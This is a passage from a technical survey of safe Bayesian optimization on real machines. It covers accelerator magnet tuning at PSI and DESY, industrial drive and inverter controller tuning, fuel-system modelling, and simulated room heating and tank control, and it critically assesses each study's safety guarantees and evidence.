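The full-current experiment used an earlier configuration of the software, which had no safety margin and combined the 224 signals into a single limit. At each setting, the model received only the value of the signal closest to its limit. Combining the signals made computation faster, but Kirschner and colleagues suspect that it made the model's confidence intervals wrong. They suggest that the interlock may have been caused by a combined limit that was not smooth enough for the model, or by noise in a signal that was already very close to its limit.

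Combining the signals can hide a danger. Suppose signal A stays at −0.5 whatever the operator does, while signal B starts at −0.9 and rises by 0.3 with every step in one direction. After one step B is at −0.6, and the combined limit is still −0.5. A model of the combined limit has only flat data at this point, while a separate model of B would already have data on the rise. After three steps B reaches its limit of 0. The combined curve also has a kink where B overtakes A, and the Matérn-5/2 kernel assumes a function without kinks.

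The missing margin made the problem worse. In the earlier example, dropping the margin increases the certified distance from 6% to 7.6% of the range. Without a margin, the algorithm may also settle on a setting whose true value is just below the limit, where noise will push nearly half of the readings over it.

To fix this, the team modeled every signal separately and added the 10% margin, as in the plotted low-current experiment. This slowed the computation to about 1.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.01 seconds for the version without limits. Kirschner and colleagues expect that sharing the calculations among the signals would make it much faster.

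The paper does not report a full-current run with the improved configuration. The abstract's "up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints" combines figures from two set-ups. The search over 16 quadrupoles had one combined limit, while the search with 224 separate limits covered only five quadrupoles, at a twentieth of the current.

The two clean runs of A-LineBO-loc at full current are also weak evidence. They used the same combined limit and the same zero margin as the run that failed, so the different outcome may be due to the search direction or to luck. A method that trips the machine in half of its runs would still complete two in a row without a trip a quarter of the time.

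### What the engineers supplied

Much of the safety on HIPA came from decisions that people made before the search or while it ran.

- **Input ranges.** Each quadrupole current could change by at most 2 amperes in either direction, the range that operators normally use for tuning. System experts helped to choose the ranges so that a change of less than 10% would not suddenly push a signal to its limit. The choice of range thus helps to make the length scale of 0.2 valid.
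- **Limits.** The team selected the 224 signals and used warning levels where it could, so that a small violation would not stop the beam.
- **A safe start and a cautious order.** Every search began from a known working setting, and the first sessions took place at low current, where losses are lower.
- **Waiting times.** The software took a measurement only after the beam feedback had settled.
- **Live plots.** During a line search the operators could see the predicted loss, the predicted limits and the certified interval along the current line.

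The experts could use the plots to catch a bad model. In a synthetic example, Kirschner and colleagues show that when the length scale is too long, the plotted certified interval is too wide after the first measurement. On a new machine, they advise the operator to check the predicted safe interval for each setting after the first measurement and to shorten the length scale if the interval looks too wide. If a wrong prediction leaves the model with no safe settings, they recommend returning to an earlier safe point and restarting with a shorter length scale.

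In the 2022 study, the team also returned to SwissFEL, this time with a limit on loss readings. They combined 16 loss monitors into one signal and tuned target values for the beam's position. The number of tuned values is 10 in the text but 24 in a figure caption, as in the 2019 experiments. CMA-ES, A-LineBO and A-LineBO-loc all reached a similar pulse energy. A-LineBO's large steps often made the pulse energy drop during the search, which would disturb anyone using the X-rays. The team saw no losses with these settings, so the run shows that the step limit works but barely tests the safety limit.

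### Timing lasers at the European XFEL

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, has a different tuning problem that also involves a protection system. Its X-ray pulses must stay in step with the lasers used in experiments to within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A master laser therefore sends timing pulses through kilometres of optical fibre, and feedback controllers correct for temperature, humidity and vibration. If a subsystem's timing error exceeds a threshold, an alarm unlocks the subsystems. Locking them all again takes a long time, according to *Bayesian optimization for the optical synchronization system*, a project page from DESY, the German research centre that works on the system.

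*A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues, 2023) presents MoSaOpt, which tunes the ten gains of five controllers in this chain. It searches one line at a time, like LineBO, or one plane at a time. On each line, it first measures only at the border of the safe set, using cautious kernel settings, until the uncertainty there is small. It then freezes the safe set, re-estimates the kernel settings from the data and looks for the best gains within that set.

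Unlike the quadrotor searches by Berkenkamp and colleagues, MoSaOpt can therefore re-estimate the kernel settings. A bad re-estimate can mislead the search for the best setting, but it can't add an unsafe setting to a frozen set. The first phase still depends on the initial guess of the kernel settings. The safety proof requires kernel settings for which the pessimistic prediction is correct everywhere, and Lübsen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them takes advance knowledge that engineers usually lack.

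MoSaOpt converged faster than SafeOpt in a simulation of the European XFEL's timing system. The hardware test compared it with Nelder-Mead on a small laboratory synchronization system at DESY.

Because machine time is expensive, the next step was to learn partly from a simulator. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, use one Gaussian process for both the machine and the simulator, with an extra kernel term for how closely the two agree. The risk is that the model overestimates the agreement, because it then treats simulated safety almost like measured safety. Their method considers a whole range of plausible agreements and raises the confidence multiplier to cover it:

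new multiplier = λ · 2‖y‖/s + γ · β,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared readings, s is the noise level and β is the largest multiplier that would be needed if the agreement were known. The factors λ and γ are at least 1 and grow with the doubt about the agreement.

The formula is very cautious. Ten readings of size 1 with a noise level of 0.1 make the first term 63, even with λ at its minimum. If all ten come from the same setting, the uncertainty there falls to 0.032, and the product of the two is 2.0, twice the reading itself. With a threshold of 0, the formula would therefore not certify that setting, even though it had just passed ten times. Simulator readings also count towards ‖y‖, so they raise the multiplier while they lower the uncertainty. In such a case, a usable search would need a much smaller multiplier, which the proof would not cover. In simulations by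 Lübsen and colleagues, data from a good model sped up the search considerably compared with other safe methods.

Multi-task optimization has since reached the real timing system. Schütte (2025), in *Sub-fs Reference Timing*, presented a test with eight tunable gains on a signal path of more than 7 km. Lübsen ran the optimization, which cut the timing error from about 1.5 femtoseconds, with gains chosen by rules of thumb, to about 0.75. The result is marked as unpublished, and the slides give neither a safety limit nor the number of trials. It supports the claim that simulator data help on the real machine, but it is not evidence of certified exploration.

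### Tuning tools at other laboratories

Ordinary Bayesian optimization has been used on accelerators for longer than safe Bayesian optimization. *Bayesian optimization of a free-electron laser* (2019) describes live tuning of quadrupole groups at the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser at SLAC in California, where the method clearly outperformed the existing optimizers. Ji (2025) presented later SLAC work in *Two-stage constrained Bayesian optimization for particle accelerator tuning*, whose title refers to constrained rather than safe optimization.

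None of the reports on the PSI or DESY experiments describes daily use by operators. The HIPA runs took place in dedicated sessions, and in 2019 the SwissFEL group still described a tool for operators as its goal. SwissFEL operators already had a random-walk optimizer that often worked well if it ran long enough. *Bayesian Optimization for SASE Tuning at the European XFEL* (2023) describes the simplex method (Nelder-Mead) as widely used for pulse-energy tuning there. Bayesian optimization with little adaptation reached a comparable result. Nelder-Mead tripped HIPA at step 12, so its popularity at an X-ray laser suggests that operators there fear a bad trial less than they would on a megawatt proton machine.

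The clearest example of a deployed tool is at SuperKEKB, an electron-positron collider in Japan. Poor settings for injecting particles into its rings raise the background radiation, which can lead the protection system to abort the beam. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool whose optimizer runs only when the background level is below a threshold.

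Two 2026 studies reduced the risk of trips by giving the optimizer less freedom. In one, at TRIUMF in Canada, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026, *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*) set the focusing with a computer model of the machine and left only the steering to Bayesian optimization. The control system limited the range and speed of every change, and the loss interlocks stayed active. In three experiments with beam, this method needed a quarter to a sixth as many trials as optimizing focusing and steering together, and on average more than 90% of the beam reached its destination.

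In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, a 2026 paper on work at Los Alamos in the United States, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues warn that standard Bayesian optimization can make large, abrupt changes that may be unsafe. They start with Bayesian optimization and then switch to extremum seeking, which continuously nudges the settings and follows the response, so it can also track drift. In tests on the machine, this cut losses at the end of the linear accelerator by about 25%.

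## What has been tuned safely on industrial drives and power electronics?

A motor can repeat the same movement every few seconds, so an experimenter can run hundreds of trials, whereas accelerator teams have little beam time. A research group in Zurich used such repeated trials to tune two industrial drives (motors with their control electronics), three or four gains at a time. It reports no constraint violations in its certified hardware searches of 2021 and 2023. On one machine, the tuned gains halved the position error compared with the manufacturer's automatic tuning routine. A group in Paderborn applied SafeOpt to a power inverter, but the 17% improvement it reports comes from simulation.

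### Nested loops and their danger signals

The controller of a positioning drive usually has three nested loops. The outer loop multiplies the position error by a gain to get a desired speed. The middle loop turns the speed error into a desired torque, with one gain for the present error and another for the error accumulated over time. The inner loop controls the motor current that produces the torque. The Zurich experiments treat the current loop as well tuned and change only the outer two. Some also tune a feedforward gain, which adds torque for the planned acceleration before any error arises.

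Higher gains reduce the error until the axis starts to vibrate. Vibration appears as a peak in the frequency spectrum of the torque or speed error, so experimenters use the height of the tallest peak in a fixed frequency band as a safety signal. They may also limit the largest position error. On an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current, the main danger is excessive current, which overheats the semiconductors or triggers an emergency shutdown.

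### How GoOSE saves trials

SafeOpt expands its safe set wherever the boundary is uncertain, even in directions that contain no useful settings. GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) first uses an ordinary optimizer to pick the setting that would be best, then selects a safe trial that could certify it.

1. Build two sets. The safe set contains the settings that the model certifies under the pessimistic prediction. The optimistic set contains settings that could still prove safe if trials near the border turned out well.
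2. Let the optimizer choose the most promising setting from either set.
3. If the chosen setting is certified, run it.
4. If not, run a certified setting at the border whose result could certify it, starting with the closest. Continue until the chosen setting is either certified or ruled out. If it is ruled out, the optimizer chooses another.

With three gains, the border of the safe set can move in six directions, up or down in each gain. GoOSE pushes it only towards the optimizer's current choice. A poor choice or an overoptimistic guess wastes trials but does not endanger the machine, because every setting must pass the pessimistic test before it is used.

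König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) adapted GoOSE to drives in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*. They replaced the original algorithm's Lipschitz constant with the slope of the model's prediction, which they used only for the optimistic set. A particle swarm searches for the next setting, as in the four-gain quadrotor experiments, and context variables represent changes in load or friction. Each condition needs at least one known safe setting, as each flying speed did on the quadrotor.

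### A rotary drive under changing conditions

König and colleagues tested this version on a motor-driven rotary axis of a kind common in semiconductor and photonics equipment. They tuned the position gain, the speed gain and the speed loop's integral time constant. They started from (15, 0.05, 3), a cautious controller that an engineer can derive from a simple physical model. They scored each controller by its average position error and set limits on torque vibration and on the largest position error. The confidence multiplier was 3.

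The printed search range for the speed gain, 0.1 to 0.11, excludes the seed. The lower end was probably 0.01, which would fit the 11 values the group used for this gain in its grid search.

In the first hardware test, the group changed the feedforward gain after every 50 trials, four times in total, to values between 0.9 and 1.1, and gave the gain to the model as a context variable. The search did not converge in the first 50 trials, but it converged in 16 trials in the last condition because the model could reuse what it had learned in the others. In the second test, the group wrapped elastic bands around the axis after 100 trials to increase friction and later removed them. The model received the average motor torque as a stand-in for friction. The tracking error rose at first, then came close to its earlier value within 10 trials. Neither test produced a violation.

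In a run without the context variable, the best gains for the unchanged drive were (25, 0.07, 3). With the assumed length scales of 30, 0.03 and 3, that setting is only about three quarters of a length scale from the seed, so two or three certified steps could reach it. The search did not have to go far largely because the seed was good and the length scales were long, and the drive's behaviour evidently justified both.

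In the same run, the algorithm without the context variable kept the old gains after the feedforward gain changed. The error was higher, and some trials broke the limits, mostly the one on tracking error. This was a mild test, since König and colleagues say the feedforward gain hardly affects which controllers are stable.

They tested a more dangerous change only in simulation, by doubling the moment of inertia and then restoring it. The heavier load tolerated aggressive gains, so the algorithm certified them. When the load became light again, an algorithm without the context variable still treated those gains as safe and broke both limits several times. With the context variable, ten simulated runs had no violations. The algorithm inferred the inertia from noise in the speed signal, so on a real drive the certificate would also depend on how well that noise tracks the load.

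Gradual wear is harder to handle because it may not show up on any sensor. In another simulation, the group let friction rise by 30% over 300 trials and used time itself as the context variable, so that old readings gradually counted for less. Under the assumed formula, a reading 300 trials old still has a similarity of 0.985 to a new one at the same setting, which adds a safety margin of only about half a prior standard deviation at a multiplier of 3. There were no safety violations, but the drift was slow and steady, as the formula assumes.

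### When the noise depends on the setting

A semiconductor manufacturer wants a machine that is accurate every time, not only on average. Some gains give a small average error but scatter more from one movement to the next. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, present RaGoOSE, which measures each setting ten times and models the scatter as well as the average. It then minimizes

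average error + α · noise variance,

where α sets how heavily scatter counts. With α at 0, only the average matters.

The group tested RaGoOSE on one linear axis of a Schneeberger Linear Technology positioning system that holds its position to about a nanometre. RaGoOSE tuned a position gain, two speed gains and the acceleration feedforward gain, starting from hand-tuned values of 200, 600, 1,000 and 0. The safety constraint limited vibration in the speed error, and the group set that limit after a few earlier experiments, which the certificate did not cover. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes tests of a version of SafeOpt without a candidate grid on a stage from the same manufacturer.

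It ran one search with α at 0 and one with α at 100. Each tested 100 settings, with ten movements per setting, and neither had a violation. Even if the 200 settings were independent trials, this result would still be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1.5% per setting.

| Source of the gains | Average error (nm) | Noise variance (nm²) | Error + 100 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in auto-tuner | 4.99 | 0.0058 | 5.57 |
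| RaGoOSE, α = 0 | 2.46 | 0.0092 | 3.38 |
| RaGoOSE, α = 100 | 2.54 | 0.0083 | 3.38 |

Compared with the auto-tuner, both searches halved the average error but raised the noise variance by 43% to 58%. The two searches tie on the risk-averse score, shown for all three results in the last column, so counting the noise made no difference to the quality of the final gains. König and colleagues explain that the most accurate settings happened to lie in the low-noise region. The search with α at 100 did, however, spend fewer trials on noisy settings.

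Some of the gain over the auto-tuner may come from also tuning the acceleration feedforward, which the auto-tuner left at 0 and both searches set slightly above 0.8. The study does not separately report the improvement over the hand-tuned seed, so the auto-tuner is the only baseline.

With ten repeats, each round took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the 2021 method, so 100 rounds lasted almost an hour instead of less than three minutes. The repeats also did little for safety, because RaGoOSE models varying noise only in the position error and still assumes constant noise in the vibration signal, which determines whether a setting may run. On an artificial test function, its violation rate was 0.03%, compared with 0.07% for GoOSE. If each of the 30 runs had the stated 200 rounds, that is two violations against four, a difference that could easily be chance.

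Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, close this gap in theory. They compute a high-probability bound from sampled noise and build it into the confidence intervals for safety. The bound also covers noise that varies with the setting or occasionally produces large outliers. Their robot test tuned a controller for a Franka arm in simulation.

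### Tuning while the job changes

In a factory, the load and the length of the movement may change from one job to the next. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas et al., 2024) therefore added payload and step size as context variables when tuning the same four gains on the same kind of stage. It also removed GoOSE's separate search for border settings, because that search took longer to compute with every new measurement.

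The new version gets the same effect from its priors. The cost model initially predicts that any untried setting will do at least as well as the best result so far, while the safety model initially treats every untried setting as unsafe. The optimizer can choose only certified settings, and it tends to pick the uncertain ones at the border of the certified set. This is faster and simpler, but both exploration and safety now depend on an engineer choosing the priors well.

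On the real stage, the group first ran 135 trials with 10 mm movements, switching the payload between 0.4 and 2 kg every 15 trials. After three switches, the algorithm found the best gains for each load almost at once. A second run of 300 trials used random step sizes and regular payload changes. The declared safe seed was again (200, 600, 1,000, 0), but the starting data in both runs also included feedforward gains of 1 and 2. The engineers had to know that these gains were acceptable, since no certificate covered them.

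The group compared GoOSE's gains with those from the auto-tuner and from a table of about 1,900 measured combinations, interpolated between measured conditions. GoOSE was more accurate than the auto-tuner, and neither broke the vibration limit at any step size. The interpolated table often broke it. With a 6 mm step, which lay between two measured step sizes, its gains made the axis unstable and triggered the emergency stop. This is a good reason to keep uncertainty in the model, because interpolation alone doesn't show which values are untested. However, the comparison covers only the gains each method finally recommended, so it is weaker evidence about the trials during the search.

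In the hardware tests, the group simulated drift over time by adding a growing error to the measured position, and gave the algorithm the size of that error as a context variable. With this information, the algorithm kept adjusting the gains and held the cost near its minimum, while a version without it had trouble reaching the optimum. A real machine would first need a way to measure its drift.

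The controller alternates between an active phase, in which it learns, and a passive phase, in which it uses the best certified gains for the current job. It restarts learning when it detects a new job or when a violation occurs. Violations in the passive phase are therefore expected, and they trigger a correction much like the restarts on the quadrotor after a change.

The group also computed gains for several jobs in parallel to keep up with the machine. One scheme predicts the coming jobs and prepares gains only for those, but an unexpected change can leave the machine with gains meant for another job, which König and colleagues warn may be unsafe. The other scheme keeps a table of gains for all jobs, so it handles unexpected changes, but it is slower. In the hardware test, it added no data to the model for the first 75 seconds because it was still updating the table. If the gains for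 a job are not ready, the machine runs on the safe seed.

### Current and voltage control in an inverter

A microgrid is a small local power network that can run on its own, fed by batteries or solar panels through inverters. An engineer can calculate an inverter's controller gains from its circuit values, but parts vary in production and age unevenly, and the loads are unknown. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Data-Driven Power Electronics Control Design in Microgrids*, Weber, Heid and colleagues (2021) therefore used the calculated gains as the seed and improved them with SafeOpt. They tuned two gains of the current loop, starting from (0.04, 12), and two of the voltage loop around it, starting from (0.0175, 12).

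The safety value falls as the tracking error grows. It is also lowered by a logarithmic penalty once the current exceeds its nominal 12 A, and this penalty grows without limit towards 16 A, where parts may fail or the inverter shuts down. The seed scores 1. The safety threshold is 0, which is the score of the stricter of two reference cases, a phase lag of 5 degrees and an amplitude error of 10%.

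Weber and colleagues first ran SafeOpt in a simulator, with component values randomized around nominal with a 10% tolerance. The certificate failed in one run where they varied a single gain. The score stayed almost constant over a wide range of gains and then fell steeply. With a long length scale, SafeOpt tried a gain past the drop because earlier readings gave no sign of it. A length scale short enough to catch the drop would have made the search very slow on the flat part. They say the failed trial would presumably have caused an emergency shutdown on a real inverter.

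The penalty for exceeding the nominal current probably helped make the edge so steep. At a single time step, being 1 A off target lowers the score by 0.25 points, while going 1 A over the nominal current lowers it by 23. The Matérn-3/2 model uses one length scale everywhere, so it poorly fits a score that is flat up to 12 A and falls sharply beyond it. Modelling peak current as a separate safety signal, as SafeOpt-MC allows, would give the model a smoother function to learn and data on the rising current before it reaches 12 A.

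After choosing length scales in simulation, the group found current gains of (0.024, 24), which scored 17% better in simulation than the calculated gains. It then moved the procedure to a laboratory inverter and reports that the transfer succeeded. This experience supports testing a kernel on a simulated machine with realistic variation before trusting it on hardware, though the test works only if the simulator reproduces the sharp drop in performance.

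### Tuning several controllers together

Each loop adds gains and therefore trials. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) addresses machines with several coupled controllers, where one trial may take minutes and strain the hardware. The method combines an additive model with a search that works in stages. In its simplest form, an additive model treats the safety value as a sum of separate functions, one for each gain:

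f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b).

If this is true, an engineer who has tested the seed, a higher position gain alone and a higher speed gain alone can predict the value with both gains raised. It equals the sum of the two single-change readings minus the seed reading. The model can therefore certify that combination without any trial near it, which saves trials.

An additive model with no interaction terms can miss dangerous interactions between gains. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and changing either of two gains alone lowers the safety value from 1.5 to 1.0. The model then predicts 0.5 for both changes together, which is still safe. But in a nested controller, a higher speed gain changes how the position loop responds, and the two changes together could cause vibration that neither causes alone. The model therefore needs terms for the gains that interact, and an engineer has to know which ones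 they are.

### Searches that accept violations

A drive can often tolerate a bad trial, so constrained Bayesian optimization, which may break limits during the search, is a viable alternative. In the 2021 simulations of the rotary drive, it matched GoOSE's accuracy in about 18 trials, while GoOSE needed 35.5. Five of the 18 trials broke a limit, some by a wide margin. When a trial takes only a second or two, GoOSE's extra trials take less than a minute, which is a small delay for avoiding these violations.

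König and colleagues also describe a compromise that adds a logarithmic barrier to the cost, similar to the penalty that Weber and colleagues used. The barrier raises the cost of settings near the limit, which reduces violations compared with constrained Bayesian optimization. Violations can still occur because the algorithm learns the true cost of a setting only by running it. Weber and colleagues instead put their penalty inside a certified search, so SafeOpt had to predict an acceptable score before each trial.

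According to the 2021 study, narrowing the search range can also limit violations in a single tuning session on a new machine. Narrowing the range does not work for a controller that keeps adapting, since gains that are safe with one load may be unsafe with another. The certificate is therefore most useful during production, when vibration in a trial may spoil a workpiece.

The published experiments come close to that situation but don't quite match it. Manufacturers use this type of stage for production and quality control, and the 2024 version can learn while the machine moves. But the experimenters chose the loads and step sizes, and in the test of the parallel schemes, the algorithm that predicts jobs was given all the jobs in advance.

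## What has been learned safely in buildings, fuel systems and process plants?

An industrial drive can finish a trial in two seconds, but a room's heating controller gets about one trial a day. Buildings also respond differently as the weather changes, and process plants respond differently as the feedstock changes. The safety limits concern temperature, pressure or liquid level. The clearest hardware result comes from a petrol car, where a safe learning method measured 25 operating points of the fuel system in each of two runs and exceeded the pressure limit once across both runs. The room-heating and tank studies described here ran in simulators.

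### Learning a model instead of finding the best setting

Engineers calibrating an engine often want an accurate model of it so they can tune controllers or test software without the car. They need measurements from the whole safe operating range, but time on a test vehicle is limited. Safe active learning chooses these measurements one at a time.

1. Fit one Gaussian process to the output the engineers want to model and another to a safety value.
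2. Rule out every candidate whose predicted probability of being safe is below a target, such as 99%.
3. Measure the remaining candidate at which the output model is most uncertain.
4. Add the result to both models and repeat.

The usual measure of information is entropy, which for a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ is ½·ln(2πeσ²). It depends only on σ, so the most uncertain point is also the most informative. Suppose candidate A has a σ of 0.8 and a 97% chance of being safe, while candidate B has a σ of 0.5 and a 99.5% chance. With a safety target of 99%, the algorithm measures B, although A would add more information.

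Unlike SafeOpt, safe active learning also measures settings that cannot be the best, because the model has to be accurate there too.

Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined the entropy rule with a Gaussian process classifier that separates safe from unsafe regions, and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. They tested the method on a policy search for balancing an inverted pendulum. The fuel-system experiments came later and used a considerably changed algorithm.

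### A car's fuel system

In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues tested the method on a car with a 1.4-litre petrol engine. By their account, this was its first test on a real system. An engine-driven pump pushes fuel into the rail, a high-pressure pipe that feeds the injectors. The algorithm varied the engine speed and the volume of fuel the pump delivers per stroke, while the engine's own control unit set the injection time. The group wanted to model the rail pressure while keeping it below a maximum. The safety value was 1 − p/p_max, where p is the rail pressure, so it is 0 at the limit.

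An engine can't jump from one speed to another, and fast changes can make the pressure overshoot. The path between two measurements therefore has to be safe too. Experiments had shown that a straight line between two safe points could cross an unsafe region, so the group routed every move through one central safe point. Before approving a candidate point, the algorithm checked several waypoints between it and the centre. This works if the straight line from the centre to every safe point stays in the safe region, which the group considered a sufficient approximation.

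Schreiter and colleagues had assumed that the kernel settings were known in advance, but Schillinger and colleagues estimated them during the search. To avoid length scales that were too long, they fixed the safety model's length scales at a quarter of each input's range for the first five steps. They then capped them at a quarter of the range until the tenth point and at half until the twentieth. For a starting point at half the pressure limit and a multiplier of 2, these settings would certify a first step of about 6% of an input's range.

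They tested the caps in simulation against the obvious alternative, in which an expert marks a safe region, engineers measure some points there, and the algorithm keeps the kernel settings fitted to those points. The expert's region covered about 20% of the true safe region. Each run had 25 points in total, and the numbers below are averages over ten runs.

| Points measured in the expert's region | Points over the limit | Model error |
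|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 | 0.590 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.134 |
| None (kernel settings learned during the search, with caps) | 0.8 | 0.039 |

With only five starting points, almost three quarters of the 20 points that the algorithm chose were unsafe. Twenty starting points avoided nearly all violations but left only five measurements for the rest of the safe region, so the model was worse. Even with a suitable number of starting points, the algorithm often jumped far outside the expert's region on its first steps, whereas the capped version expanded steadily. The simulated fuel system was a Gaussian process fitted to measurements, which favours any method that assumes a Gaussian process.

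On the car, the capped version chose one unsafe point in two runs, and that point was close to the border. When a point is unsafe to measure, the automation measures a replacement just inside the border. One violation in 50 points is compatible with a true violation rate from well under 1% to about 10%. Schillinger and colleagues give no figures for the pressure limit or the probability target, so readers can't compare this record with the certified guarantee.

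The final model had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for a plan that spread 25 points evenly over the range. That plan ignored the pressure limit and would be hard to carry out in that form, so the 13% higher error is a modest drawback of respecting the limit. The safety model classified 93% of the safe test points as safe, and none of the unsafe ones.

### Signals that change over time

Those tests measured steady operating points. To predict the pressure while a driver accelerates, a model also needs data from changing inputs. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 paper, therefore uses short ramps instead of single points. Each ramp starts where the previous one ended, so the algorithm chooses only the end point, which is an engine speed and a pump signal. The model predicts the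 pressure from seven current and past values of these two inputs.

A ramp passes the safety test if the predicted probability that all five of its sampled points are safe is above 1 − α. The safety theorem adds up the risks of the individual ramps, so for N ramps and a total failure probability of δ, the engineer sets α = δ/N. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5%, α is 0.0002, so each ramp needs a predicted 99.98% chance of being safe. The theorem also assumes that the initial data already give the safety model correct uncertainties, so it does not solve the problem of choosing a suitable kernel.

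Zimmer and colleagues applied the method to a high-pressure injection system with a limit of 18 MPa. They began with 25 trajectories around a safe point chosen by an expert and then ran 250 ramps. For comparison, they picked ramps at random from those that passed the same safety test. They present the system as physical hardware, though the main text gives no details of the rig.

The α used is unclear because the corrected text prints 0.5 and 0.8 side by side. By the paper's definition, an α of 0.8 would allow ramps with only slightly more than a 20% chance of being safe. The numbers may instead be the required probability of safety, but then each ramp could still fail with a probability of 20% to 50%. Over 250 ramps these risks add up to far more than 1, so under either reading the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole run.

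Box plots over five repetitions show the model error and the share of unsafe ramps, but the main text gives no counts. The system interrupts a ramp when the pressure exceeds the maximum, and the algorithm records that ramp as unsafe. A pressure monitor therefore protected the hardware whatever the value of α.

A second theorem shows that the model's average uncertainty falls as data accumulate, with an upper bound that scales as (ln n)^(d+1)/n after n ramps, where d is the number of model inputs. With seven inputs, that expression rises until n reaches about 3,000, so the bound is of little use for a run of 250 ramps.

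The safety value may also have made the limit harder to predict. Zimmer and colleagues define it as

z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ),

where ψ is the pressure, ψ_max is the limit and λ sets how sharply the value drops near the limit. With a λ of 2 MPa, chosen here only as an illustration, z is 0.98 at 10 MPa, 0.86 at 14 MPa and 0 at 18 MPa. Readings far below the limit all look much alike, as they did in the inverter simulation by Weber and colleagues, where SafeOpt ran past a sharp drop. Schillinger and colleagues chose a linear safety value and warn that a steep crossing at the limit speeds up exploration but raises the risk when the kernel settings are wrong.

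High safety targets also take a lot of computation to check. Zimmer and colleagues estimate the probability that a whole ramp is safe by drawing random samples from the model. At a failure probability of 0.0002, it takes 5,000 draws on average to see one failure. Tebbe and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, need far fewer samples because they derive a provable bound from the median of the model's highest value along the trajectory. They validated the method on a real-world engine example. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends safe active learning to functions that change over time.

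*Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (Schillinger, 2019) compares dynamic safe active learning with a more conventional procedure. In the conventional procedure, the engineer first finds the border of the safe region with steady measurements, then designs test signals that vary over time but stay inside it. During the test, a supervising controller takes over if the predicted output rises above a threshold, and an emergency shutdown follows at a higher, hard limit. Because these safeguards act during the run, the engineer doesn't have to predict beforehand whether a whole trajectory is safe. Schillinger applied this procedure to the fuel system and to an engine's charge-air system.

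### Room heating at one trial a day

Heating a room well depends more on good controller settings than on a good model. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned the two gains of the controller that opens and closes a radiator's hot-water valve. Each trial lasted a day and ran on a simulator from Siemens that models sunshine, people and equipment as well as the heating.

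The cost function was a weighted sum of the room's warm-up time, temperature overshoot, valve movement and a measure of hot-water use. The first three also had hard limits. The limit on warm-up time protects comfort by ensuring that the room is ready when people arrive, provided the heating starts early enough. The limit on valve movement protects the valve and prevents temperature swings.

The context variable was the outside temperature at the start of each heating day. Its effect is hard to work out in advance because a room loses more heat in cold weather, but the heating system also sends hotter water to the radiators, so the same valve movement has a larger effect. Fiducioso and colleagues therefore let the model learn the combined effect from data. They treated sunshine, open windows and other disturbances as noise.

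They found that SafeOpt explored too slowly for this task, with performance still poor after a whole heating season. A hundred extra trials take a few minutes on a drive but more than three months in a building. Their algorithm instead picks the pair of certified gains with the lowest optimistic cost estimate. It doesn't deliberately enlarge the safe set, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck far from the optimum in unfavourable cases. In their simulations, the safe set grew anyway and the algorithm soon found good gains.

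Over a simulated heating season, the cost fell by 32% compared with the existing controller settings. The cost combines comfort, valve wear and hot-water use, so this isn't a 32% energy saving. The figure also depends on how Fiducioso and colleagues weighted the four parts of the cost and how well the simulator represents a real room.

### Three water tanks

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, certify each control action instead of a whole trial. Their simulated plant has three connected water tanks, each with an adjustable outlet valve, and a pump that feeds the middle tank. The water levels must stay between 45% and 87%. They leave hardware tests to future work.

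The engineer supplies a linear model of the plant near its normal operating point and a controller that stabilises this model. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the linear model and the plant's true behaviour. The certificate uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the operating point and grows with distance from it. Once a second, the algorithm looks for valve openings that are as close as possible to the standard controller's choice and satisfy

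predicted change in V + β · (model uncertainty) · (slope of V) ≤ −λV,

where λ sets how quickly V has to shrink. If the condition holds, V falls even in the worst case that the uncertainty allows, so the levels cannot drift away from the operating point. As the model learns, the uncertainty shrinks and the algorithm can certify a larger region. When no valve opening satisfies the condition, the algorithm may relax it at a penalty, and the safety theorem does not cover those steps.

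The experiment started with 200 measurements taken near steady operation. Without the safety layer, the level in the third tank fell to 44.8% after about 131 seconds, below the 45% limit. With it, five iterations over about 2,000 seconds produced no violations. The difference is small, since the target when the dip occurred was 45.2%, only 0.2 points above the limit, and the controller without the safety layer missed it by 0.4 points.

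An absence of violations also doesn't confirm the certificate's assumptions. In a simpler test with two variables, Tonini and colleagues recorded no violations in 12 iterations, but during the first three, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained only 37% of the test values, so the safety margins were far too narrow. For the second tank, a common smooth kernel covered only 54% of the test values, while the Matérn-3/2 kernel covered 99.9%. The group recommends checking the model against held-out data, which can reveal this problem before the algorithm runs on a plant.

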